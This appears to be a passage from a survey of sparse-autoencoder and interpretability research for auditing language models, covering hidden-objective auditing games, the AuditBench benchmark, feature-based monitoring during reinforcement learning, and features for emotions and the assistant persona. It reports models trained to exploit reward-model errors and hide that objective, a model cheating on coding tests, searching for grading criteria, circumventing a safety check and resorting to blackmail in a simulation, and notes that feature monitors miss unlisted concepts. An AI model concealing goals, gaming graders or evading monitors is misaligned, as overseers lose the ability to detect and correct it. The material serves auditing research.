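1. The researcher gave the model the text "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. They read through the features active on this text until they came to one that concerned errors in reward models.
3. They looked at the training texts on which that feature fired most strongly, which were the invented documents.
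4. With these documents in hand, a team could get the full list of errors by reading them or by asking the model what it knew about the subject.

The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The other teams' breakthrough was finding the documents, so the result shows how useful the data was. It doesn't show how a team would do with the data but without the model's internals. Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams.

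For this step, the SAE had no advantage over an ordinary search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning. Given the same sentence about concerning behaviours, the search engine found the incriminating documents just as well, because they also discuss AI systems with unintended behaviours. Before trying the search engine, the organisers thought the SAE had extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

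One search began with a strange output, an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. Searching the training data with the recipe returned other recipes. The features active while the model wrote it included some for cooking, but also some for errors in reward models. Switching the reward-model features on and off affected whether the model added chocolate. This is the study's strongest result for finding unanticipated concepts, because someone reading an omelette recipe would be unlikely to think of testing for reward models.

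Conditions were favourable, however, because the SAE's training text included the invented documents, so the dictionary could learn a feature for them. One reader suggested that much of this might fail if a model learned its objective through reinforcement learning, with no documents describing it. Marks agreed that the documents plausibly mattered a lot for all the auditing methods.

### A replication with a ready-made dictionary

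Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, removed one of these advantages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same documents and taught it to exploit the errors and conceal the objective. They then searched the model with an existing SAE whose training had not included the documents or the modified model.

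It was also harder to extract information from their replica. In the original game, the model revealed information about reward models in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation and in 11.4% when it continued a description of the assistant. Both rates were close to zero for the replica.

Sheshadri and colleagues then added up each feature's strength across many prompts, on the "assistant" token that introduces the model's replies, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of them fired exactly where the model exploited an error: when it inserted a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It also fired on the invented documents.

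This shows that a ready-made dictionary can contain a feature linking all these behaviours, but it is weaker evidence that an auditor would find it. The researchers already knew the answer and did not run a blind game. In the original Llama model, the feature fires mainly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor who looked up its usual meaning might well have dismissed it.

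### Giving the search to an agent

A language-model agent can read far more feature labels than a person can, and it can test its guesses by talking to the model under study. Bricken, Wang and colleagues tested such an agent on Anthropic's auditing game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. It won 13% of the time, and in single runs it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%.

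Inspecting features and searching the training data by meaning mattered most for winning the game. But Bricken and colleagues developed the agent on this same game, so it may do worse elsewhere.

A broader test in February 2026 gave much less favourable results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained all of them not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses per run.

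With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the target and returned all the results. The best tool had the target continue plain text outside the chat format. With it, the agent found the behaviour in 58.0% of runs. SAEs helped little on any type of model. The hardest models were those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

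SAEs did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one version of that model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, but with two of the black-box tools it found the bias in 15. The SAE's active features included AI governance and criticism of government. On a model that cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. *AuditBench* uses the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool produces relevant evidence that the agent fails to use.

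Part of the poor result may come from the filter. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts, took the 50 strongest features on each token, and discarded tokens whose features didn't share a theme. In the chocolate omelette case, the revealing features were about reward models and appeared among features about cooking, and a filter like this could discard tokens with that mix. Ranking by strength can also miss features like the one for the Lakers. So *AuditBench* is good evidence against expecting an agent to do better when given a list of strong features, but it didn't test attribution or a contrast designed by an experienced auditor. Haiku 4.5 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, and the gap may narrow with more capable agents.

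The benchmark is also narrower than a search for concepts, because each hidden behaviour eventually shows in what the model writes, so enough well-chosen prompts can expose it. Prompting helps less when the model represents a concept but never expresses it, and no comparable benchmark covers that case.

### Monitoring with chosen features

Once auditors have found useful features, they can monitor them continuously. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the report on the model's testing, describes how Anthropic did this during reinforcement learning, when the model practised tasks and received rewards. The company trained an SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It then contrasted pairs of texts to find features for chosen concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, cheating to gain reward and awareness of being tested. It later added features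 that stood out when researchers studied individual transcripts.

For each sampled transcript, the system recorded the highest strength that each chosen feature reached. It flagged the transcript if any feature's highest strength was in the top 1% for that feature relative to a calibration set. This threshold still flags many transcripts. If 50 features were independent and new transcripts resembled the calibration set, about 39% of transcripts would be flagged ($1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$). Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the system removed groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

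In one flagged episode, a feature for strategic manipulation fired as the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing fired while it considered this workaround.

Readers can easily infer too much from the feature names in such cases. In a separate investigation, features for policy violations and secrecy fired as the model worked around a safety check. A second method, which turns activations into written descriptions, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of circumventing a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The guilt feature may likewise have tracked the breaking of an implied rule. Such activations are a good reason to read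 the transcript. In the file-deletion case, the transcript showed a problem with the training task.

Monitoring covers far more text than a person could read, but only for features already on the list. The system would not flag a concept missing from the list, however strongly its feature activated. Researchers added some features after a slower, open-ended search in which they read individual transcripts.

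## Features for people, emotions and social relations

A person feature responds to a particular person or kind of person, a mind feature to someone's mental state, and a social feature to how people treat one another. A feature counts as one of these only if the text it responds to attributes something to someone. One Claude 3 Sonnet feature fires on discussions of neuroscience books and psychology courses. A keyword search for "mind" might return it, but it is not a mind feature because it represents an academic subject.

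### Words, situations and steering

Firing on a word such as "sad" is weak evidence that a feature represents a mental state. Most texts containing the word are about sadness, so the feature's top examples will look convincing even if it doesn't fire on a description of a funeral that doesn't use the word. The evidence is stronger if the feature also fires on sad situations described in other words.

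A successful steering test doesn't show that a feature detects situations rather than just particular words. Strengthening a feature that detects only the word "sad" might still make the model produce gloomy text.

Templeton and colleagues checked whether a concept was present when its feature fired. They had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations per feature, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the feature cleanly identified. Strong activations scored well, and weak ones scored lower. They had more trouble measuring whether a feature fires whenever its concept is present, because it is hard to generate an unbiased set of texts about an abstract concept. The four features they examined most closely in this way were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport. The evidence for features about people and emotions is mainly example texts and a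 few experiments.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

These dictionaries, published in May 2024, were the first large case. The same group had earlier applied the method to a model with a single layer, and it was unclear whether it would work on a commercial one. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, each with fewer than 300 active features per token on average and at least 65% of the variance explained:

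| Features | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The training text resembled the model's pretraining data and contained no chat-format conversations, although the model was the finished chatbot.

The dictionaries contain features for many famous people, including Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. These features fire on descriptions and historical context as well as names. One excerpt for the Thatcher feature describes watching "her" enter Downing Street, and one for the Earhart feature is about her disappearance during a flight around the world.

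The sadness feature fires on text about crying, mourning and a woman who has just lost her husband. One of its top texts explains that a drop of water under the eye in a drawing means the face is crying. The feature for wanting to be alone fires on "I just need space to think" and "I need to be by myself for a bit". The inner-conflict feature, which was active before the false claim to have forgotten a word, also fires on people who are "torn" or "conflicted". In each case the wording varies while the state of mind stays roughly the same, so these features respond to more than a single word.

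Some social features are less tied to particular words. One that Templeton and colleagues labelled "treacherous turns" fires on text about a company that brings in advertisements once it dominates a market, a prosecutor who may break a promise after a confession, and a woman who might leave once things go her way. In each text, one party gains an advantage and then turns, or might turn, on the other.

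The dictionaries also contain separate features for sycophantic and sarcastic praise. The sycophantic-praise feature fires on flattery of emperors and masters, such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". The sarcastic-praise feature fires when, for example, someone says another person's brain is so big that it sticks out of their ears. Flattery and sarcasm can use much the same words, so separate features suggest that the model represents the speaker's intention. When Templeton and colleagues set the sycophantic-praise feature to five times its maximum strength, the model lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

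Another feature's label, "empathy", is more doubtful. Its top texts include "I'm an orphan too", "I have braces, too" and "I drink, too". Templeton and colleagues also describe it as a "yeah, me too" feature, which fits better. People say such things to show sympathy, but the examples would fit a feature for claiming something in common equally well.

One feature concerns awareness of gender bias in professions and fires on people discussing it, as in the observation that most schoolteachers are women while most professors are men. When this feature was strengthened, the model continued a sentence about a nurse with female pronouns and a remark on the history of nursing as a female profession. An auditor testing for gender bias might have expected a feature for the stereotype itself and not thought to look for one that fires on discussion of it.

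These examples can't show how much of a dictionary concerns people and minds. Templeton and colleagues found them by hand, often by searching for a concept they already had in mind, and presented them as a sample of what the dictionaries contain. They also warn that a feature for something like flattery is weak evidence of how a model behaves, since the human writing used to train models includes descriptions of flattery.

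### How the model gets from "alone" to "sad"

The earlier attribution example used the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The prompt doesn't name an emotion, but two mental-state features, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, contributed most to the model predicting "sad" over "happy".

Templeton and colleagues report that the first feature is active from the word "alone" onwards, so it tracks what John has said, while the sadness feature is active on "John feels", before the model has written any emotion word. Removing either feature reduces the model's preference for "sad" over "happy", and no other feature has a larger effect. From this, Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model has partly predicted John's mood by its middle layer but still processes the content of his statement afterwards.

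The experiment doesn't show that the first feature switches on the second. Both features are directions in the same layer, and while a transformer reads a prompt, activations in one layer can affect only later layers. The model must have computed the sadness feature from something in its earlier layers, which this dictionary doesn't cover. The choice of "happy" as the alternative also matters, because someone who wants to be alone may be tired or angry, and comparing "sad" with "angry" might have pointed to other features.

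Even so, the sadness feature is among the best evidence for a mental-state feature in these dictionaries. It fires without an emotion word, on a token where the task requires inferring a state of mind, and it affects the model's answer.

### Emotions in open dictionaries

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they rely on dictionaries for models with public weights. *Llama Scope* (2024) released 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, covering four positions in each of its 32 layers. Each dictionary has either 32,000 or 128,000 features, and about 10% of the features sampled had no discernible meaning. For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The widest SAEs have about a million features. The release includes versions adjusted on chat data, which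 should suit a search for social concepts in conversation better than dictionaries trained only on general text.

The developers of these suites released them mainly for others to use, and most of their own examples are not about social life. *Llama Scope* examines a cluster of 36 features for threats to humanity, including wars, pandemics and financial crises. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration (2025) focuses on safety-relevant features in the 27-billion-parameter chat model.

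*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) is the most thorough study of emotions in open dictionaries. The researchers searched seven Gemma and Llama models for features related to anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. They used 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions. Each prompt contained a text and ended just before the model would name the emotion.

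For each emotion, they took the features most active on that last token and removed them one at a time. They kept those whose removal mostly changed the score for one emotion rather than all six, then narrowed these to the smallest set with nearly the full effect. This left an average of 251 features per model, or about three per emotion in each layer. In the last layers of Gemma 2 9B, removing the set for an emotion changed up to about 80% of the previously correct answers.

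Fear depended on a few strong features, while disgust was spread over many weak ones. Disgust and anger shared more features than any other pair of emotions. When Shu and colleagues copied the strengths of the disgust features into texts about other emotions, the model often answered "anger". Part of this overlap may be real, since people who feel disgusted are often also angry and each text had only one label.

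The six emotions were fixed in advance, but the features showed finer distinctions within some of them. In some models, disgust split into revulsion at contamination and disapproval of people who break social norms. An auditor who trained a single probe for disgust would have missed this split. Joy split into joy with other people and joy at an achievement or reward. Sadness mostly remained a single group centered on loss.

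Shu and colleagues then learned one multiplier for each selected feature. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this raised the average score for recognising disgust from 0.42 to 0.68 and the average over all six emotions from 0.60 to 0.70. To check that the model wasn't just responding to telltale words, they removed texts containing words or word pairs closely tied to a label. On the remaining texts, the same multipliers raised the average from 0.54 to 0.65.

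That check covers the words in the input but not the word the model is about to write. Shu and colleagues selected features by their effect on the score for an emotion's name at the token just before the name, so some of these features may mean "the next word is fear" rather than "this person is afraid". The effects grow in later layers, which would fit that explanation but also a gradual inference about the writer.

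Other projects use SAEs to change a model's emotional behaviour or personality. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) steers emotion-related features at the output of a chosen layer, and *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) retrieves and steers features for personality traits such as neuroticism. Both papers also look for concepts chosen beforehand.

### Generosity in the Dictator Game

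*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies altruism. In the Dictator Game, a standard economics experiment, a player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous recipient. A purely selfish player gives nothing, so economists commonly treat the amount given as a measure of altruism.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct played the game under pairs of prompts that differed in one word, telling it to be either generous or selfish. It gave away 49.1% on average when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. With neither instruction it gave 46.4%, well above the average of about 28% for people.

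Zhang and colleagues used ready-made SAEs for all 32 layers to pick the 2,048 features most strongly associated with the difference between the prompts. The set is broader than its 0.024% share of all features suggests, because it averages 64 features per layer and nearly all the other features are inactive on any given token.

The researchers interpreted the set by looking at which words each feature made more likely. About two thirds of the strategy-related features made words of self-interest, such as "zero" and "minimal", more likely, and the rest did the same for words of fairness, such as "split" and "equal". Other features made emotional words more likely, mostly negative ones such as "hate". The researchers also separated features that were more active on multi-step reasoning tasks from those more active on quick associative judgements.

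Then they kept the generous prompt but gave selected features the strengths they had under the selfish one. Doing this to the 328 reasoning features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing the 327 quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and changing a similarly sized random set of unclassified features lowered it by 0.6. Changing the strategy features also had a substantial effect, while changing the emotional ones did little. Subtracting the average activations under the two prompts would have given a single direction for generosity, without showing that fairness and self-interest matter more here than sentiment.

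Zhang and colleagues combined the classified features into one steering direction and tested it in other games, without giving the model any instruction about character. In the Trust Game, where an investor decides how much money to send to another player, steering raised the model's average investment from 16.4% to 43.2% of its money, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 2.8%. Steering barely affected three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so the direction doesn't just make the model write larger numbers.

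It is less clear whether the direction represents altruism. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it. Steering towards generosity made the model offer more, but it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept. Someone who insists on a larger share for themselves is not being more altruistic, though they may care more about fairness. A direction for dividing money evenly would explain this result better, and it would fit words such as "split" and "equal". The puzzles don't test this because they involve no division of money. A useful control would be to have the model divide money between two accounts of its own.

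### A fixed list of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) provides more detailed evidence about mental states than any of the dictionary studies, but it was not an open search, because the researchers began with a list of 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one direction per word without using a dictionary.

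Emotion directions respond to a situation even when the text doesn't name the emotion. In one test, a user felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. The prompts differed only in the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, so a detector for emotional words could not have distinguished them. With the larger, dangerous dose, the activation moved further along the "terrified" direction in the later layers, even though the user was cheerful.

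Steering also had large effects. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. In a simulated company where the model could use blackmail, it did so in 22% of cases without steering. Steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero.

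The directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the words being processed, not a lasting mood of the user or the model. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

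This unsuccessful search did find a representation outside the list, for "deflected" emotion, where a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. The 171 words could not have led to it directly, because it is a relation between what a character might be expected to feel and what they show. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical reply, points out that the study also found separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. This resembles the distinction between "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, which also depends on whose turn it is.

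Sofroniew and colleagues describe their results as "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion. They say this does not imply that the model feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (June 2026), the affective scientists Goldenberg and Gross argue that even this weaker term claims too much. They hold that an emotion must involve both interpreting a situation in light of its context and reorganising processing in response. A frightened person's attention narrows and their decisions speed up, for example, and these changes are part of the fear.

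Goldenberg and Gross think the evidence is mixed. The model picks up emotional significance flexibly, but a consistent direction for each emotion doesn't match the human brain, where activity varies between people and between instances of the same emotion. They think the directions are better described as representations of emotion concepts. The study's method gives this criticism some support, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single direction however much the stories differ. The existence of a "fear" direction therefore doesn't show that every instance of fear looks alike inside the model.

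Goldenberg and Gross's argument about reorganised processing is weaker. They say that the computation has a fixed structure and that the model shows no narrowing of attention, but the experiments they discuss measured the model's writing and preferences, not its attention. A transformer's layers are fixed, but the weight it gives each earlier token depends on its activations. An experimenter could steer the model with "afraid" and measure whether it attends more to the threatening parts of a text, and for how long.

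The dispute changes little for an auditor who only wants to know which concepts a model represents. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* also treats the evidence for this claim as the strongest. The objection matters when someone finds a "desperate" direction active and concludes that the model is desperate, because the same direction is active when the model reads a story about a desperate stranger.

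## Features for the model itself and its assistant role

It is hard enough to tell whether an active emotion feature concerns the model or someone in the text. With features for "I", assistants or AI, the mistake is even easier to make, because a dictionary can contain a "self-concept" in at least four senses:

- First-person words. Such a feature fires on "I" and "me" in anyone's writing, including a nineteenth-century diary.
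- The assistant as a speaker. This feature fires on the assistant's side of a dialogue, whatever the subject.
- AI in general. This one fires on a newspaper article about robots, with no dialogue or first person in it.
- The model's own present state. This feature has to change when something inside the model changes and the text stays the same.

Only a feature for the model's present state would carry information that the model could not have learned from other people's writing.

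### Questions about the model, compared with the weather

Templeton and colleagues put four questions to Claude 3 Sonnet in its usual chat format: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" They looked for the features in the one-million-feature dictionary that were most active across these questions, and dropped any that were also active on "What is the weather today?" They published twelve of the features that were left. Sorted by the sense each seems closest to, they are:

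| Closest sense | What the features respond to, according to their labels |
|---|---|
| First-person words | Speakers or writers referring to themselves |
| The assistant as a speaker | Employees doing a service job; "I'm fine" and other positive but insincere answers |
| AI in general | Androids and other artificial beings; robots called "he" or "she"; AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity; statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency |
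| The model's present state | None |
| None of these | Ghosts, souls and angels; being trapped or contained; fictional characters who realise they are fictional; negation and absence; reported speech |

Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. The list fits that conclusion, but the weather question is a weak control because it matches the other questions in format but doesn't ask about anyone's inner life. The "I'm fine" feature would probably also be active if one person asked another "How are you doing?" Asking a human character the same four questions would show which features relate to the model.

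The control also removed some features an auditor would want to find. Any feature active on every chat prompt was also active on the weather question, so the filter would have dropped a general feature for the assistant's role. Templeton and colleagues looked separately at which features were active across a wide variety of chat prompts, and found features for dialogue and for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa.

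The lack of a feature for the model's present state is also weak evidence. Because its training text contained no chats, the dictionary had little chance to learn a feature for anything that occurs only while the model is acting as the assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model builds its assistant from the representations it already uses for people, fictional characters and other AI systems, citing the Claude 3 Sonnet features as support. But it notes that reused representations may be easier to interpret than ones learned from scratch in later training. If so, researchers would find mostly reused representations even if both kinds were common.

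### Suppressing the assistant feature

One feature fired especially consistently on chat prompts. In ordinary text, it fires on dialogue and on people or things called assistants. Its top examples include lines spoken by a host, a secretary and a video-game character. Templeton and colleagues set this feature to minus two times its maximum strength and asked the model "Who are you?" Normally, the model introduced itself as an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic. With the feature suppressed, it answered, "I am a person who is here to help you."

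They offer this as one piece of evidence for their speculation that the feature plays an important role in representing the assistant persona. The result does suggest that the feature affects how the model describes itself. However, the reply still offered help but no longer identified the speaker as an AI, which is strange for a feature that also fires on human secretaries. Perhaps the model infers that it is an AI partly from signs that an assistant is speaking, and suppressing the feature hid those signs.

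The intervention also did more than remove the feature. Feature strengths in an SAE are never negative, so setting one below zero pushes the activation in the opposite direction, whose meaning can't be inferred from the dictionary. Setting the strength to zero would test the feature's contribution more cleanly.

### When the model is denying what the feature names

Templeton and colleagues warn that an active feature for consciousness does not imply that the model is conscious, and that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply malicious goals. The model might use emotion features to tell someone that it has no emotions, or a feature for harmful AI to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

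This reading fits several of the twelve features. The prompts ended just where the model's reply would begin, so some features may already concern that reply. If the model is about to write that, as an AI, it has no feelings, one would expect features for negation and for statements that machines lack human qualities. Such denials are common enough that *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) introduced a benchmark that ranks 115 models by how often they deny having experiences.

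A researcher could test this reading by keeping the question fixed and supplying the first words of the reply, so that the model affirms having feelings in one version and denies it in the other. If the feature is equally active in both, it represents the topic. If it is active only in the denial, it probably helps produce the denial. The researcher could then ask the model whether a toaster has feelings. If the feature is just as active in that denial, it has no special connection to the model. Attribution could also show whether the feature raises the probability of the denial's first words.

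These tests also would not settle whether a feature corresponds to a concept the system is using or to a property of the system. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility that it may be a property, with the example of a sycophancy feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic. The model might have the goal of flattering the user, or it might be flattering without representing that it does so. Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for sycophantic praise also fires on flattery written by other people, so it at least isn't specific to the model's own conduct.

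### The assistant, a dog and a story

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed dictionary study of the assistant role, which it compares with other speakers. The study used Gemma 3 4B and ready-made SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 at three of the model's 34 layers. The researchers collected 42,500 samples in which the model answered as itself, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. In most of the conversations, a user expressed an emotion.

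The researchers measured features on the tokens between the user's turn and the reply, and on "you" in the user's text and "I" in the model's. This helps separate the assistant's role from first-person words, since the stories also contain "I". They dropped features that were rare, equally active for every kind of speaker, or dependent on the exact wording of the prompt, then steered with each remaining feature at plus and minus twice its peak strength. Fifteen of these features made the output more like the assistant's.

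Four of these features made the model break from the character or story to comment on the task. Six gave characters the assistant's habits, such as asking whether the user had any questions. The other five introduced the model's own identity, including one for being artificial and a narrower one for Gemma as a language model developed by Google.

The habit and identity features were often active while the model played a character. The feature for being artificial fired in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character, and the Gemma feature in 11% to 68%. A feature for validating the user's emotions fired in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every character. When the model wrote stories, nearly all the habit and identity features fired in at most 2.2% of samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a core of the assistant remains when the model plays a character but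 not when it writes about one. They report that the main findings also hold in Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the contrast may come from the prompts. In the assistant and role-play samples, the user confides in the assistant or the character it plays, while in the story samples the user only requests a story. A feature for validating a user's emotions would likely fire in the first two kinds of sample and not in the third, even if it had nothing to do with who is speaking. The Gemma feature is harder to explain this way, because a prompt in which a user confides in a dog has nothing to do with Google.

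In this study, too, a feature's effect under steering doesn't always match the text on which it fires. The four features that make the assistant appear as a commentator are not mainly active when the assistant is speaking, and one of them fires at the start of stories. If the same is true of some features in Claude 3 Sonnet, changing the model's identity by suppressing a feature doesn't show that the feature represents that identity.

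In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without a dictionary. In three larger models, they took the difference in mean activations between the default assistant and 275 roles, such as "bard" and "consultant". Steering away from the assistant along this direction made the models more willing to identify as someone else. The direction also exists in a Gemma model with no chat training, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. This supports the idea that the assistant's role is assembled from roles in ordinary text. However, a single direction measures only how far a model is from its default, whereas the dictionary separates the model's habits from its identity.

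Lu and colleagues also found that models tend to move away from the default assistant in conversations about their own processes or with emotionally vulnerable users. Danilov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a feature for speaking as an immersed character, which fired in 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples but in 23% of those in which the user expressed stress. Asking a model "What is it like to be you?" could therefore change which character answers, and some of the features that stand out may belong to that character.

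### Steering during questions about experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tested whether a model's claims to be conscious are a kind of role-play. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. Then they asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment. While it answered, they steered it with two to four SAE features at a time, all labelled as related to deception or role-play.

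When Berg and colleagues suppressed these features, the model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials. When they amplified them, it did so in 16%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the claims were role-play. They suggest that, taken at face value, the result means the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious.

Berg and colleagues also checked some simpler explanations. The same steering produced no claims of experience after prompts about Roman history or about consciousness as a topic, so it doesn't make the model say yes regardless of context. It also had little effect on how the model responded to requests for violent or sexual content, which counts against a general loosening of safety training. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. They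 think the features may track honesty in general. But the gap could also arise if amplification made the model less accurate than usual and suppression made it no more honest.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, favours an explanation that Berg and colleagues list among their limitations. The model may be imitating how people write about their experiences without representing this as a performance, so role-play features would not be involved. This would explain why the claims don't depend on those features, but not why suppressing them makes the claims more common. That increase may occur because negative steering pushes the activation away from the features' direction even on tokens where the features were inactive.

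Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence of an inner state only if it is about the system producing it and depends on the state it reports. She traced a small open model's denials of consciousness to the example dialogues used in its later training. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the dialogues for this model, OLMo 2 1B, compared with 0.28 times per billion in a corpus close to its pretraining text. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies when asked directly, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines.

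Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. Larger models may give steadier answers, but that would not make the answers better evidence if the steadiness also came from training. Finding the mechanism behind a report isn't enough either. She discusses an experiment in which Kim and colleagues steered models with the difference between activations for affirming and denying consciousness. The answers changed, as expected, because the direction had been built from them. The steering by Berg and colleagues has the same problem, since it shows what changes the report but has no independent measure of experience to compare it with.

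### Reports that can be checked

Researchers can check a model's self-report by creating the reported state themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding the direction for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. The input text is the same with and without the injection, so a difference in the answers must come from inside the model.

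*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran this test on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. The model reported an injection in about 39% of the trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. The version without chat training reported an injection in about 40% of both kinds of trial, so its answers gave no indication of whether there had been one.

Transcoders showed part of the mechanism. Some features in late layers, called gates, are most active when there is no injection and push the model towards answering "No". Holding the most influential gates at their normal strengths during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their injection strengths when there was no injection raised detection from zero to as much as 25.1%. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers each respond weakly to injections and together suppress the gates.

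An injection may push a model towards answering "Yes", but this can't fully explain why Gemma reports injections. Godet found a similar push in another model, on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. In Gemma, the researchers injected the difference between two concepts in both directions. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both times, whereas a single "Yes" direction could explain only one of the two reports.

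Lederman and Mahowald raise a different objection. They found that some of the effect may arise because the model, in its altered state, assigns the text a low probability. The model would still be responding to an internal change, but less directly. The ability may also be very narrow. The most mundane explanation offered in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* is that the model has several separate circuits, each for one kind of report. The paper found no evidence of a general mechanism for monitoring the model's own thoughts.

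The same test can show whether trained denials hide accurate reports. With a weaker injection, removing the direction responsible for refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the rate of false reports rose only from 0% to 7.3%, so most of the additional reports were correct. The experiment by Berg and colleagues has no such check on the additional claims of consciousness.

These features are the best candidates so far for carrying information about a model's present state, but no one would find them by their labels. Many gates fire on text just before or within negative answers. The features that suppress these gates include some for interjections and one for geological terms, which responds when the injected concept is granite.

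## Concepts that grow stronger during further training

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers train it further on example conversations, rewards or specialised data, which can change the model in ways they did not intend. An auditor who has the versions from before and after this further training can look for features whose activity has changed. This is the simplest form of model diffing, and it reduces a dictionary of millions of features to a short list without the auditor having to choose search words.

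### Comparing two versions with one dictionary

The auditor runs both versions on the same prompts, passes both sets of activations through the same dictionary, and averages each feature's strength over all the tokens. The change in feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \text{average of } f_i(x_{\text{after}}) - \text{average of } f_i(x_{\text{before}})$$

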